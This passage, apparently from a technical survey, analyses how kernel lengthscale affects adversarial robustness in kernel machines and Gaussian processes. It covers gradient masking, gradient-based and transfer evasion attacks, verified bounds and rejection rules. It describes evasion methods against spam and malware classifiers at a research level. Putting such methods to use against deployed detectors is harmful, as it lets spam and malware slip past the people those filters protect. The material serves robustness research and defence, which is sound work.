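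But neither criterion takes an adversary into account, and the fitted value can be far from what a concern for smoothness would suggest. For a Gaussian process without noise, maximising the marginal likelihood means minimising

yᵀK⁻¹y + log det K.

For the two points with labels +1 and −1, this is 2/(1 − κ) + log(1 − κ²). It increases with κ, so the best κ is zero and the fitted lengthscale shrinks towards zero. The Jacobian formula gave an infinite lengthscale for the same two points. Both choices put the boundary at 0.5.

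Fitting ℓ also changes how predictions depend on the training outputs. Barthelmé and colleagues point out that with ℓ and λ fixed, the prediction is a linear function of those outputs, so the effect of changing one of them is easy to calculate. When the data also determine ℓ, the prediction is generally no longer linear, because changing one output can change ℓ and therefore the kernel everywhere.

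Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, prove that fitting the lengthscale by maximum likelihood can make a model unstable. For Matérn-type kernels and noiseless training outputs, the fitted lengthscale is infinite if all the outputs differ from the prior mean by the same constant. For any other outputs it is finite but can be arbitrarily large. They prove that leave-one-out cross-validation also gives an infinite lengthscale for constant outputs, and that estimating the height of the kernel at the same time does not prevent this.

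Two inputs at distance 1 show the effect with a Gaussian kernel. If their outputs are 1 and 1 + η for a small η, the likelihood is highest at a lengthscale ℓ of about 1/η. Outputs of 1 and 1.1 give ℓ ≈ 10, and outputs of 1 and 1.01 give ℓ ≈ 100, so changing one training output by 0.09 multiplies the lengthscale by about ten.

The predictions need not change much. In the limit that Karvonen and Oates study, the mean prediction tends to the constant value of the labels, while the predicted variance goes to zero. The instability therefore mainly affects the model's confidence, which matters for a system that rejects uncertain inputs and much less for one that uses only the sign of the score. Constant labels also cannot occur when a classifier is trained on both classes.

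Assuming some noise in the outputs, which amounts to using a positive λ, makes the problem of fitting the lengthscale ℓ well-posed. But in numerical tests by Karvonen and Oates, a large enough noise term again led to an infinite lengthscale, presumably because noise could then account for all the variation. The fitted ℓ therefore depends on λ, so an experimenter who changes λ and refits ℓ changes both.

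Cross-validation over both C and ℓ has a further difficulty, because quite different pairs can predict equally well. For wide kernels, every pair with the same C/ℓ² gives nearly the same classifier. Even with narrower kernels, Keerthi and Lin's two searches on an image dataset gave very different values of C and ℓ but the same test error of 2.5%. Accuracy on unaltered data gave no reason to prefer either pair, although the two classifiers may differ in how far their boundaries lie from the data.

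## Why a short lengthscale can also resist attack, or appear to

A Gaussian kernel machine with a short lengthscale ℓ has steep slopes, so by the smoothness argument it should be easy to attack. Attacks on such models still sometimes fail, for two reasons. The decision boundary may actually be far from the inputs, since a steep score doesn't have to cross zero nearby. Or the boundary may be within reach, but the score is so flat between the training inputs that a gradient-based attack fails to find it.

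### The nearest-neighbour limit

Take a Gaussian kernel machine that fits its labels exactly and has no offset. As ℓ shrinks, the similarity between any two different training inputs approaches zero, and each coefficient αᵢ approaches the label yᵢ. With rᵢ for the distance from x to training input i, the score becomes

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−rᵢ²/2ℓ²).

As the lengthscale ℓ shrinks, the nearest training input soon outweighs all the others. If it is 0.4 away and the next is 0.6 away, its term in the score is 1.5 times as large at ℓ = 0.5 and 22,000 times as large at ℓ = 0.1. The sign of the score is then the label of the nearest training input, as in a nearest-neighbour classifier. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Distance-Based Classifiers* (2021) treats that classifier as the limit of a kernel classifier, and *How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants* (Paccolat, Spigler and Wyart, 2020) makes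 the same point about SVMs whose lengthscale is far below the spacing of the training data.

In this limit the lengthscale no longer affects the decision distance. Suppose an input is at distance s from the nearest training input of its own class and at a larger distance t from the nearest one of the other class. Moving the input by δ raises s by at most δ and lowers t by at most δ, so the predicted class cannot change until δ reaches (t − s)/2. In the earlier example with training inputs at 0 and 1, this gives each a decision distance of 0.5. At ℓ = 0.1 the norm-times-distance bound guarantees only 0.076, because it accounts for the steep slopes near the training inputs.

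This no longer holds when the model has an offset, as it does in most SVM software. When ℓ is very short and C is large enough for an exact fit, the offset tends to (n₊ − n₋)/n, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 600 positive and 400 negative examples, the offset is 0.2, and so is every score far from the data. The model then predicts the negative class only within 1.9ℓ of a negative training input. At ℓ = 0.1, an adversary can flip a negative training example by moving it 0.19, even if the nearest positive example is much farther away.

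### When copying the nearest label is robust

The distance (t − s)/2 is large when opposite labels are far apart and test inputs lie close to training inputs of their own class. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, prove that label noise violates the first condition: if both labels have a positive probability around an input, its decision distance shrinks to zero as the training set grows. This resembles Peng and Yang's curse of sample size in regression. Accuracy is a poor indicator of this shrinkage, since nearest-neighbour accuracy still approaches 82% with 10% label noise.

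Voting among many neighbours averages out the noise, but the theorem by Wang and colleagues requires on the order of √(dn log n) neighbours. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about 23,000, ignoring constants. They consider this impractical and instead remove training examples until those with opposite labels are far apart. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) also finds that enough neighbours for the best accuracy can be too few for robustness.

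Robustness is much better without noise. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies a kernel classifier that averages the training labels, weighted by similarity. If the two classes are more than 2r apart and the kernel is Gaussian, with a lengthscale that shrinks to zero as the training set grows, robust accuracy approaches 100% at every budget below r. The theorem does not cover a fitted SVM, whose coefficients equal the labels only in the limit.

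A classifier can become perfectly accurate on such data without becoming robust. One example is the histogram classifier, which divides the input space into cells and takes a vote in each. On two separated half-moons with an L∞ budget of 0.1, its robust accuracy approached 50%, while that of the nearest-neighbour classifier approached 100%. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also construct a kernel whose value stops falling beyond a short distance. Every training input then gets an equal vote on a faraway point, so the larger class wins, much as it does in an SVM with an offset.

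Image datasets seem to meet the separation condition. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest L∞ distance between a test image and a training image of another class.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

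They prove that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Its score is smooth because it is a difference of distances to the two classes. But the proof uses the distance to every possible member of a class, and a real training set contains only a sample. A test image may be almost as far from the nearest training image in its own class as from the nearest in another class, which makes (t − s)/2 small. The norms also differ, since a Gaussian kernel measures L2 distance, and an L∞ perturbation of 0.1 on an MNIST image can have an L2 length of 2.8. The measurements therefore show that robust classifiers are possible on these datasets, but not that a Gaussian kernel machine with a short lengthscale is robust.

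Such a machine also learns slowly in high dimensions. Paccolat and colleagues studied data whose label depends on only one coordinate, with no gap between the classes. With a very short lengthscale, the test error of an SVM trained on n points in d dimensions falls as n^(−1/d). With a Laplacian kernel with a long lengthscale, it falls as n^(−d/(3d−2)), according to a heuristic argument that their simulations support. In 15 dimensions, roughly the effective dimension of MNIST, halving the error takes about 33,000 times as much data with the short lengthscale and about 7 times as much with the long one.

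### A bound from the nearest opposite label

The nearest example of the other class also determines a bound on attack success for Gaussian processes, which Maeshima and Otsuka (2024) prove in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*. Their classifier fits a Gaussian process to labels of ±1, draws a random value from the predicted normal distribution and reports its sign. Let x₁ be a training input and x₂ the nearest one with the other label. If an adversary perturbs x₁, the probability of the wrong class is at most

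Φ(−μ/σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that a process trained on x₁ and x₂ alone would predict at the worst perturbation of that size. Using only two points is safe for σ, because further training data can only reduce the variance. For μ it is an assumption that the other examples barely change the mean. (The full theorem subtracts an allowance for their effect.) The assumption is most plausible when the lengthscale is short.

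Maeshima and Otsuka tested the bound on pairs of ImageNet classes with 500 images each. They moved each image of one class by an L2 distance of 10 towards the nearest image of the other, which was on average 90 away. With no allowance for the other examples, the bound held for at least about 99% of images at every kernel setting. For a kernel of height 1, the largest bound in each class pair averaged 0.39 at ℓ = 2.2 and 0.32 at ℓ = 5, so the shorter lengthscale gave the weaker guarantee. The published formula implies higher values than these. At ℓ = 2.2, a move of 10 reduces the predicted mean to about 0.00005, which makes the bound almost exactly 0.5.

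The random draw explains why this seems to contradict the nearest-neighbour limit. In the earlier example with training inputs at 0 and 1, moving the first to 0.3 leaves the predicted mean with the correct sign at every ℓ, so a classifier that used that sign would still be right. At ℓ = 1 the mean is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so a random draw gives the wrong class with a probability of 0.1%. At ℓ = 0.1 the mean is 0.011 and the standard deviation is almost 1, so the probability rises to 49.6%. The bound therefore measures how confident the model remains more than how far away its boundary is.

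### How a flat score stops a gradient attack

The same small scores also make an attack harder. If the training inputs are at 0 and 1 and the fit is exact, the slope at the boundary depends on ℓ as follows.

| ℓ | Steepest slope | Slope at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Suppose an attack starts at 0.1 and repeatedly moves by 0.01 times the slope. At ℓ = 0.5 it crosses the boundary after about 20 steps. At ℓ = 0.1 its first steps are larger, but it needs about 9,000 of them, nearly all close to the boundary, where the score is almost zero.

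An attacker can avoid this by fixing the length of each step, but the direction may also be wrong. Suppose the two training inputs are at (0, 0) and (1, 0) in a plane, and the attack starts from (0, 0.1). The shortest way to the boundary is straight to the right. At ℓ = 0.5, the first step is within 33 degrees of that direction. At ℓ = 0.1, the kernel at (1, 0) contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the attack moves straight up, directly away from (0, 0). Every later step also goes straight up, so the attack never reaches the other class.

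This is gradient masking, in which a model looks more robust than it is because its gradients don't lead an attack to perturbations that would succeed. In this example, the boundary is 0.5 away from the input. The model is robust at a budget of 0.3, since no perturbation that small can reach the boundary. At a budget of 0.6, a successful perturbation exists but the attack doesn't find it, so the model wrongly appears robust.

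### The same models under two attacks

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, first showed the effect on toy data with two features. They trained two Gaussian-kernel SVMs, one with γ = 100 and one with γ = 10,000, corresponding to lengthscales of 0.071 and 0.0071. Both classified every test input correctly. Attacks from two chosen inputs reached the first model's boundary. Against the second model, attacks from the same inputs either moved away from the boundary or needed far more steps.

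They then attacked SVMs trained on MNIST, on the USPS set of handwritten digits and on Spambase, a collection of emails. An attack succeeded if it changed the predicted class within 30 steps.

| Task | γ | ℓ | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, make a 1 look like a 2 | 0.125 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 36% |
| | 0.1 | 2.2 | 99.8% | 90% |
| | 0.05 | 3.2 | 99.5% | 100% |
| USPS, make a 1 look like a 0 | 0.06 | 2.9 | 99.4% | 8% |
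| | 0.03 | 4.1 | 99.5% | 67% |
| | 0.01 | 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Spambase, make spam look legitimate | 100 | 0.07 | 91.4% | 13% |
| | 50 | 0.10 | 92.1% | 19% |
| | 20 | 0.16 | 92.6% | 35% |

On MNIST, lengthening ℓ by about a tenth raised the attack's success rate from 36% to 90% with almost no change in accuracy. On Spambase, the rate rose more gradually. Against linear SVMs on MNIST, the attack always succeeded. Some of these comparisons also varied C, but Han and Rubinstein report that C had much less influence than γ.

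They found that attacks failed more often when support vectors (the training inputs with nonzero coefficients) of opposite classes were far apart relative to the lengthscale. Either mechanism could produce this pattern, because a wide gap between the classes both increases the decision distance and creates the flat region where the gradient gives an attack little direction.

A second attack on ten-class models separates the two explanations. Ordinary gradient descent lowers the score of the predicted class, but with a narrow kernel the scores of other classes may fall with it, leaving the ranking unchanged. Han and Rubinstein instead lowered the ratio of the highest score to the second highest. To see why this helps, suppose both scores are positive and each comes almost entirely from one training input, x₁ for the predicted class and x₂ for the runner-up. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances of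 x₁ and x₂ from the attacked input x, the logarithm of the ratio is (r₂² − r₁²)/2ℓ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is (x₁ − x₂)/ℓ², so lowering the ratio moves x in the direction from x₁ to x₂, however small the scores have become.

On MNIST models with ℓ = 1, ordinary gradient descent had succeeded on about 24% of test images, while the new attack succeeded on 100%. It changed the pixels by a total of about 18, or 0.023 per pixel, slightly less than the 19 to 21 needed against linear SVMs. The apparent robustness of these models was therefore almost entirely gradient masking. The new attack also succeeded every time at other values of γ between 0.01 and 10. On USPS it raised the success rate only from 38% to 71%, and the second-highest score was always negative, so the ratio is unreliable there.

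The ratio doesn't work for two-class models, whose scores are negatives of each other, so it hasn't been used to check the results in the table. A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Han and Rubinstein conclude that less smoothness protects against gradient descent, but explicitly deny that a larger γ makes a model robust.

### Finding the boundary without gradients

The simplest check is a search along the line between a test input and a training input that the model assigns to another class. The search evaluates the model at the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different predicted classes, and repeats. Ten evaluations locate a boundary crossing to within a thousandth of the original distance. Flat scores do not affect the search because it uses only predicted classes. In the example, a search from (0, 0.1) towards (1, 0) finds the boundary at a distance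 of 0.5025, and the true decision distance is 0.5.

Any crossing gives an upper limit on the decision distance. An attacker can lower the limit by trying many target inputs and then moving along the boundary towards the original input. Other gradient-free attacks make random changes and keep those that lower the score. Yadav and colleagues used checks of this kind on their kernel machines. Such attacks can also miss a nearby boundary, because in high dimensions a random change is seldom in a useful direction.

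Robustness can also be tested with perturbations designed for another model, as Demontis and colleagues did. Han and Rubinstein trained five Gaussian-kernel SVMs on separate parts of MNIST, then used the ratio attack on one to create perturbations for another. These perturbations succeeded on 65% to 72% of images, compared with 24% for direct gradient descent on models of the same kind. An attacker without access to the target model therefore did better than one who had full access but followed its gradients.

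### Verified bounds for Gaussian processes

Proving that no perturbation within a budget changes the class requires a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020) computes one for a model that reports class probabilities. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to regression and more kernels.

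Their algorithm searches a box of allowed inputs around a test point for the lowest probability of the predicted class. It first bounds the predicted mean and variance over the whole box, which gives a lower limit on this minimum. Evaluating the model at any point in the box gives an upper limit. If the two limits are too far apart, the algorithm splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part, starting with the part that has the smallest lower limit. A finite number of splits is guaranteed to bring the limits within any chosen tolerance of each other.

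The two-point example at ℓ = 0.1 shows the idea more simply, with the score in place of the probability. Over the interval from 0 to 0.4, the kernel at 0 is never below 0.00034 and the kernel at 1 is never above 0.00000002, so the score stays positive and no input in the interval can change class. Over the interval from 0 to 0.6, the same calculation does not rule out a negative score. Splitting the interval a few times leads to the part from 0.45 to 0.6, whose midpoint has a negative score and so is an adversarial example. None of these steps depends on the size of the gradient.

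Blaas and colleagues compared their bounds with a gradient attack on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, a spam dataset and images of 3s and 8s from MNIST. In the synthetic case, the gradient at the chosen input pointed away from the boundary, and the attack failed at every budget even though the bounds proved that adversarial examples existed. The attack also failed on an MNIST image when it could change the selected pixels over their whole range, and the bounds again showed that adversarial examples existed. On the spam data, where the model was nearly linear around the chosen input, the attack worked. These results prove that masking occurs in Gaussian processes, but each comes from a single input, so they don't show how often it occurs.

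For 50 test inputs per dataset, they also measured the difference between the highest and lowest class probability within a box. This difference was about five times smaller on the synthetic and MNIST data when they approximated the model's predictions with expectation propagation instead of the cruder Laplace method. More rounds of fitting the kernel parameters also reduced it. Fitting can change both the lengthscale ℓ and the kernel's height, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of ℓ. A smaller range of probabilities also does not necessarily mean that the boundary is farther away.

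The main limitation is the amount of computation, because in the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of features that the adversary may change. Patanè and colleagues reduced their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images to 14×14 pixels, and for the two-class comparisons with the gradient attack they let the adversary change only a few selected pixels. A very short lengthscale adds to the difficulty because it can bring the lowest probability in the box very close to 0.5. Patanè and colleagues usually stopped when the limits on the probability were within 0.01 of each other, but if the lowest probability is 0.5001, only a much smaller tolerance can settle whether the class changes.

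### Rejecting inputs far from the data

A model with a short lengthscale gives scores near zero to inputs far from all its training data, and a Gaussian process also has high variance there. The system can use either signal to reject an input, for instance by passing it to a person instead of classifying it. Grosse and colleagues tested rejection with Gaussian processes.

Suppose the system in the two-point example rejects every input with a score between −0.1 and 0.1. An adversary starting at 0 can then aim for either a rejection or a wrong answer that the system accepts.

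| ℓ | Distance to a rejection | Distance to an accepted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

At ℓ = 0.1, rejection increases the distance to a wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.79. At ℓ = 0.5 it adds very little, because the score passes quickly through the rejected range. The protection comes from the same flat region that misleads gradient attacks, but it also works against attackers who don't follow the gradient. An attacker who knows the rejection rule can still succeed with a larger perturbation that moves the input close to a training example of the other class.

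A short lengthscale can also make the system reject ordinary inputs. At ℓ = 0.1, it rejects an unaltered input at 0.3 that it would otherwise have classified correctly. In high dimensions, most test inputs may be many lengthscales from any training input, and the system would then reject nearly all of them. In the ImageNet experiment by Maeshima and Otsuka, the nearest image of the other class was on average 18 to 40 lengthscales away. If images of the same class were at comparable distances from each other, a rule based on similarity would have accepted almost no new images.

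Rejection also makes the attack easier if the adversary only wants to prevent a correct answer. At ℓ = 0.1, a move of 0.21 forces a rejection, which is less than half the distance needed to change the class without the rule. This may be acceptable for a malware detector that blocks rejected files. But a rejection is itself a failure in a system that must always answer, or whose human reviewers an attacker could overwhelm, and there the rule lowers robust accuracy.

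## Experiments that vary the lengthscale

Shortening the lengthscale can stop a gradient attack from finding the decision boundary even if the boundary hasn't moved, so experiments that vary the lengthscale have to distinguish real robustness from failed attacks. Three groups have varied the lengthscale on real data. Smith and colleagues mostly found that longer lengthscales were safer, while Yadav and colleagues found that shorter ones generally were, at least with a Laplacian kernel. Grosse and colleagues found that whether longer or shorter lengthscales were safer depended on the attack.

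### Attacks transferred from other models

For each of eight two-class tasks, Grosse and colleagues trained one Gaussian process classifier with a short lengthscale and another with a long one. They tried many lengthscales, chose two that gave similar accuracy, and let the software fit the other kernel parameters.

| Task | Short ℓ | Accuracy | Long ℓ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files (Hidost) | 0.5 | 98.4% | 1.9 | 99.6% |
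| Android malware (DREBIN) | 0.5 | 94.0% | 1.9 | 94.8% |
| Spam | 0.3 | 91.7% | 5 | 90.2% |
| Forged banknotes | 0.3 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| MNIST, 9 and 1 | 1 | 98.3% | 8 | 99.5% |
| MNIST, 3 and 8 | 1 | 93.4% | 8 | 97.1% |
| SVHN, 9 and 1 | 8 | 88.5% | 16 | 87.6% |
| SVHN, 1 and 0 | 8 | 88.7% | 16 | 88.7% |

They expected the classifier with the long lengthscale to be more robust, because a flatter score changes less under the same perturbation. To test this, they designed perturbations for neural networks, a linear SVM and a separate Gaussian process, and applied them to both classifiers. Some attacks changed every feature by the same amount ε in a single step. Others searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the source model misclassify the input.

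The short lengthscale did better overall, and especially against single-step attacks with ε above 0.01. The long lengthscale did better mainly against the finely optimised attacks, such as those that minimise the L2 norm. (The text and the caption of the main graph disagree about which sign favours which lengthscale, but the written conclusions are consistent.)

A finely optimised perturbation stops just past the source model's boundary, so it fails if the Gaussian process has its boundary slightly farther out. A single large step can carry the input well beyond the training data, as Grosse and colleagues illustrate with two half-moons of points. With a long lengthscale, the model remains confident far from the data and assigns the overshooting input to the wrong class, whereas with a short lengthscale it gives the input a score of almost zero.

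A classifier that cannot reject inputs assigns such inputs a default class, which may be correct by chance. When the models could reject inputs with a score of zero, and rejections counted as successes, the long lengthscale lost its advantage in many cases. Rejection made no difference to the long-lengthscale models. It helped the short-lengthscale models or left them unchanged, except in two cases on the Hidost data, where the default class happened to be correct.

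The DREBIN results show how much a model with a short lengthscale can depend on the default. Adding rejection reduced accuracy on unaltered apps from 94.0% to 54.4% at ℓ = 0.5, but left it at 94.8% at ℓ = 1.9. If features are coded as 0 or 1, an app that differs from a training app in ten features has a similarity to it of only 2 × 10⁻⁹ at ℓ = 0.5, so the model probably had almost no evidence about many of the apps it classified correctly.

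Grosse and colleagues conclude that changing the curvature only changes which attacks succeed. Their experiment supports this for transferred attacks but provides little evidence about distance to the decision boundary, because an attacker who knew the Gaussian process could design better perturbations for either model.

### A guarantee on the number of altered features

Smith and colleagues avoided depending on a particular attack by proving a lower limit on how many features an adversary must change. In this setting, usually called an L0 attack, the adversary may set each chosen feature to any allowed value. The guarantee covers every possible input, including those outside the test set.

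A percentile-based measure counts the features needed to move the score from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the training scores. The gap between these percentiles shrinks in proportion to the weights, whereas the gap between fixed probability thresholds stays the same. In a logistic regression on 8×8-pixel images of 3s and 5s, for example, the two largest weights were 1.26 and 1.14, so moving the predicted probability from 0.05 to 0.95 requires changing at least six pixels. (The paper counts three, because it halves the required change.) Halving every weight would raise that count to at least 11 but leave the percentile-based count unchanged.

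For logistic regression the count is exact, because each pixel's largest effect is its absolute weight times its range. A Gaussian process needs a longer argument. Its score is a sum of terms αᵢk(x, xᵢ), and a Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per feature, so changing one feature alters one factor in each term. The calculation then has three steps:

1. For each training input, find the most that changing this feature could add to its term, leaving aside the factors for the other features. Call this amount βᵢ.
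2. The total increase is at most a sum of Gaussian bumps of height βᵢ in the remaining features. Find an upper bound on that sum by searching a grid, after projecting the data onto a few directions, and add an allowance for peaks between grid points.
3. Repeat this for every feature and add up the bounds, largest first, until they reach the gap between the percentiles.

Treating each training input separately makes the bound loose, because a move that raises one term may lower another. In an example with four separate bumps in a row, moving past them can raise the score by about 1, but this bound is 4. Smith and colleagues tighten the bound by cutting the feature's range into slices and bounding every sequence of slices that the move could cross. In the example, three slices bring the bound below 1.5 for a move from the first slice to the last.

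They also ran an attack to see how close the guarantee was to the true minimum. For one model of the digits 0 and 1, with ℓ = 4, the guarantee was three pixels. A gradient-guided search from 470 confidently classified images found some that needed only five, so the true minimum for this model is between three and five.

### Longer lengthscales and logistic regression

The clearest results on the lengthscale come from full-size MNIST images of 0s and 1s, using 1,000 training images and 475 of the 784 pixels. To keep the calculation manageable, Smith and colleagues summarised the training set with four inducing points, artificial inputs fitted to stand in for the real ones. The last column of the table shows the gap divided by the number of pixels.

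| ℓ | Accuracy | Gap between percentiles | Pixels guaranteed | Gap per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5% | 12.5 | 15 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 100% | 4.9 | 76 | 0.065 |
| 21.5 | 100% | 3.5 | 44 | 0.080 |
| 46.4 | 99.0% | 2.5 | 58 | 0.044 |

Increasing ℓ from 2.2 to 10 reduced the gap to about 40% of its original size and the average effect of an influential pixel to about a thirteenth. Because the effect shrank more than the gap, the guarantee rose fivefold from about 15 pixels.

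Increasing the lengthscale beyond ℓ = 10 brought no further gain. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no two of these images can be more than 21.8 apart. The two widest kernels are therefore already close to linear, and a longer lengthscale mostly rescales the score. Smith and colleagues do not explain why the guarantee fell to 44 and then rose again, but the positions of the inducing points may have contributed.

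The guarantee also covers only confident mistakes. Moving from the 95th percentile to a boundary halfway between the two percentiles takes half the change in score. Since the most influential pixels come first in the sum, the guarantee against crossing that boundary would be at most about half as many pixels.

Gaussian processes often had a better guarantee than logistic regression with an L2 penalty. On the 8×8 images of 3s and 5s, with 100 training images, a successful attack on a Gaussian process with ℓ = 2 had to change at least three pixels, and the model's accuracy was above 80%. For logistic regression, the guarantee was two pixels and the accuracy was about 70%. The difference in accuracy is doubtful, because logistic regression reached 84.5% on the same digits in the example with the two largest weights.

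On credit applications with 14 features, an attack had to change at least three features to succeed against the Gaussian process, but only one against logistic regression. Smith and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the two classes may be compact enough to make large changes to a single feature ineffective. On spam, with 57 features, neither method had a guarantee against single-feature attacks.

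Limiting the number of inducing points also regularised the model. In the 2023 journal version, Smith and colleagues varied this number on the credit data with ℓ fixed at 2. With two points, changing one feature could move the score by at most 1.6, against a gap of 2.3 between the percentiles. With ten points, the bound was 71 and the gap 1.3, while accuracy rose only from 79% to 82%. A search over 5 million pairs of inputs confirmed the extra vulnerability, as changing one feature was enough to cross the gap in every model with six or more points. The MNIST guarantees therefore depend on the choice of four inducing points as well as on ℓ, and more points would probably have weakened them. The pattern did not hold when the task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, where the guarantee reached two pixels only with 128 points.

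### The banknote exception

Banknote authentication was the only dataset on which a very short lengthscale also gave a good guarantee. At some lengthscales, an adversary had to change at least two of the four features, compared with one for logistic regression. The Gaussian process was more accurate and more robust at the shortest lengthscale than at intermediate ones.

Smith and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When their attack set a feature to an extreme value, it often moved the input away from all the training data, where the score returns to zero, which is far from the 95th percentile.

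A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a genuine note differs from the nearest forged one by 0.3 in each of the four features. After an adversary matches one feature, the two notes are still 0.52 apart. At ℓ = 0.1, their similarity is 0.0000014, so the forged note barely affects the score. At ℓ = 1, their similarity is 0.87. With the short lengthscale, changing one feature cannot produce a confident wrong answer, but it may still bring the score so close to zero that the classifier might not choose the correct class.

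Requiring the attack to end at a confident score therefore has the same effect as letting the classifier reject uncertain inputs, and both favour short lengthscales. The exception might not have appeared with a guarantee against any change of class. Smith and colleagues tested neither possibility.

### Direct attacks on kernel ridge regression

Yadav and colleagues attacked each kernel machine directly with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient while keeping the perturbation within the budget. They varied one parameter of kernel ridge regression at a time on four image datasets: SVHN, Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (an extended version of MNIST).

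With λ fixed and a Laplacian kernel, shorter lengthscales generally gave higher robust accuracy as the attack grew stronger, but sometimes lowered accuracy on unaltered images. With a Gaussian kernel, the pattern was less regular and differed between datasets.

They also compared four Matérn kernels, from the Laplacian to the Gaussian, using the same λ and ℓ for all four. They chose values that gave each kernel close to its best clean accuracy. Smoother kernels had lower robust accuracy on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the results were close and followed no clear pattern.

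This is the most direct experimental evidence against the claim that smoother means more robust. The earlier example with three training points suggests one possible reason. Widening the Gaussian kernel moved the boundaries towards the outer inputs, but widening the Laplacian kernel did not. Nobody has tested whether something similar happens with images.

The result may also depend on the training loss. On KMNIST, with an L∞ budget of 40/255, kernel logistic regression had a robust accuracy of 73.4% with a Gaussian kernel and 12.5% with a Laplacian one. This difference is in the opposite direction, but the two models may have had different lengthscales, so it does not isolate the effect of smoothness.

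Smith and colleagues also used their guarantee to reach the opposite conclusion about the two kernels. They trained both on MNIST images reduced to 35 pixels, with ℓ = 4.

| Kernel | Accuracy | Gap between percentiles | Bound for one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 74% | 2.44 | 1.88 |
| Laplacian | 76.5% | 3.18 | 5.74 |

An attacker must change at least two pixels when the kernel is Gaussian, but the guarantee does not rule out a one-pixel attack when it is Laplacian. Smith and colleagues suspect that the difference arises mainly because the Laplacian score is steeper in places. They acknowledge that some of it comes from their method, which approximates the Laplacian kernel with a sum of seven Gaussians. They did not check whether a one-pixel attack would succeed, so a loose bound could account for the whole difference.

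The ridge penalty had less effect than the kernel. Yadav and colleagues varied λ for the Laplacian kernel with ℓ fixed. Small and moderate values of λ made little difference. Large values improved robustness to larger perturbations on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST but reduced clean accuracy. They gave no consistent benefit on SVHN.

The scale of λ may explain much of this. In these experiments, λ multiplies a penalty added to a summed loss, so with 60,000 training images a value of 1 corresponds to 0.000017 under the averaged loss. A λ of 1 has little effect on any pattern of labels whose eigenvalue is far above 1, and the eigenvalues add up to 60,000. If the lengthscale is very short, all the eigenvalues are close to 1. A λ of 1 then halves every score, which changes no decision.

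### Kernel machines and neural networks

Most of the paper by Yadav and colleagues compares kernel machines with neural networks, both tuned for accuracy on unaltered images. Each table cell gives accuracy without an attack, then under PGD with L∞ budgets of 8/255 and 20/255. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet is a much larger one.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | QMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
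| Laplacian kernel ridge regression | 90%, 66%, 30% | 93%, 87%, 70% | 98%, 97%, 90% |
| LeNet | 91%, 27%, 0% | 95%, 87%, 58% | 99%, 96%, 80% |
| WideResNet | 94%, 0%, 0% | 99%, 95%, 31% | 99%, 98%, 76% |

The kernel machine lost accuracy more slowly than WideResNet as the attack budget grew. On Fashion-MNIST, it was much more accurate at both budgets. On KMNIST and QMNIST, WideResNet was more accurate at 8/255 and less accurate only under the stronger attack.

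The advantage was smaller on harder images. In four of five two-class problems from CIFAR-10, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to 4 percentage points, but LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines against L2 attacks and better against L∞ attacks.

Some kernel machines outperformed adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST with a perturbation budget of 40/255, Gaussian kernel logistic regression had a robust accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 28.0% for a LeNet and 20.1% for a fully connected network. Both networks had been adversarially trained with a budget of 16/255, well below the one tested. Ridge regression and an SVM, also with Gaussian kernels, had only 12.5% and 16.2%, so the kernel alone does not explain the result. Logistic regression tended to have lower accuracy on unaltered images than the other models.

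Yadav and colleagues attacked models trained on tabular data, using an attack that respects constraints between features, such as the rules for a valid customer record. The neural network was clearly more robust than the kernel machines on the Adult census data, and they could not explain why. They describe kernel machines as more robust on the other two datasets, phishing websites and bank marketing. At an attack budget of 0.03, kernel ridge regression was better than the network on bank marketing (85.6% against 80.8%) but slightly worse on phishing websites (36.8% against 38.1%).

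### Learning the kernel's metric

An ordinary Gaussian or Laplacian kernel uses the same lengthscale in every direction. A recursive feature machine learns how much weight to give each direction when measuring distance. It fits a kernel machine, finds the directions in which the score varies most at the training inputs, gives those directions more weight, and fits again. Stretching a direction by a factor of 3 is equivalent to dividing its lengthscale by 3.

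On SVHN, Yadav and colleagues compared a fixed Gaussian kernel with a learned version that started from the same lengthscale of 0.05.

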